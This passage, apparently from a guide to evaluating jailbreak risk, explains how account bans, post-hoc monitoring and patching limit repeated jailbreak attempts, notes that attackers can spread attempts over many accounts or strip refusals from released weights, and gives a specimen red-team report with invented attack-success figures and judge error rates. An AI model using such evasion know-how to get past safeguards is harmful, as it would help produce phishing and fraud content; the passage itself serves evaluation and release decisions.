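If each attempt has a probability $p$ of 0.1% of succeeding and there are no bans, a patient attacker will eventually succeed. If each failed attempt has a 2% chance of leading to a ban, the attacker's chance of success drops to about 5%. But an attacker who can open 20 unconnected accounts has a 62% chance of succeeding with at least one. The protection from bans therefore depends on how well the service can link accounts that belong to one person, which a red-team test of the model does not measure.

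If an attacker needs 50 harmful answers for a long project, monitoring that checks conversations afterwards can't take back the first one, but it can stop the attacker from getting the other 49. Patching limits how long a jailbreak is useful. At 100 uses a day, people will use a jailbreak 300 times if the patch takes three days and 3,000 times if it takes a month. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Some of the delay may therefore come before the company knows about the jailbreak.

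All these limits disappear when a developer releases a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without an account, so nobody can ban them or monitor what they do. A later patch does not reach copies people already have. In the formula, $d$ is zero, so a patient attacker succeeds with any request whose success probability is above zero.

Users of an open model can also raise that probability. Timm and colleagues, who tested only hosted models, point out that providers can add defences around a hosted model, whereas an attacker with the weights can interfere directly with how the model generates text. Further training can remove the refusals, as with the attacker model in Franco's study of Fable 5. An ASR@10 for the unmodified model therefore has almost no bearing on what a determined attacker can do. Before releasing the weights, a developer should test what a copy without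 refusals can do and base the decision on that, because released weights can't be withdrawn.

### A specimen report

The following report on an imaginary hosted model contains what a reader would need to check a release decision. All the data are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Hosted model with its standard filters, tested through the public API at its default reasoning setting |
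| Requests | 400, drawn at random from a pool of 5,000 about phishing and fraud |
| Attacker | A program that sends random variations of each request in new conversations and does not learn from refusals |
| Temperature | 1.0, the only value the provider allows |
| Attempt budget | 50 per request, 20,000 in total; the service suspends accounts after about 50 suspicious prompts |
| Stopping rule | All 50 attempts on every request, whatever the results; one test, no reruns |
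| Judge | A classifier, which flagged 460 responses; people read all of these and a random 2,000 of the other 19,540 |
| Judge errors | 220 flagged responses were harmless and one of the 2,000 unflagged ones was harmful; estimated true positive rate 96%, false positive rate 1.1% |
| Corrected ASR, share of attempts | 1.25% (95% interval 0.6% to 1.9%), including about ten successes that the judge probably missed |
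| Harmless prompts blocked | 30 of 2,000 (1.5%) |
| Release rule, fixed before the test | The upper end of the 95% interval for ASR@50 must be below 20%, counting each estimated missed success as one more broken request |
| Result | Pass: 64 of 400 requests, or 16.0% (12.7% to 19.9%) |

The report also gives success rates at three numbers of attempts. The tester calculated the intervals over the 400 requests, not the 20,000 attempts:

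| | Judge alone | Successes confirmed by people | 95% interval for confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% to 1.8% |
| ASR@10 | 15.7% | 5.7% | 4.0% to 7.4% |
| ASR@50 | 50.5% | 13.5% | 10.5% to 17.2% |

The model would have failed badly on the judge's verdicts alone, because false positives build up over 50 attempts. People confirmed successes on 54 requests, and the release rule adds ten more to account for successes the judge probably missed.

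The model passes by a tenth of a percentage point. The estimate of missed successes is the weakest part of the evidence because it comes from one harmful response in a sample of 2,000. At the upper end of the estimate's 95% interval, the judge missed about 54 successes. If each of those came from a different request that had not already been counted as broken, ASR@50 would be 27% and the model would fail. Reading more of the unflagged responses could narrow the interval without any more attempts on the model.
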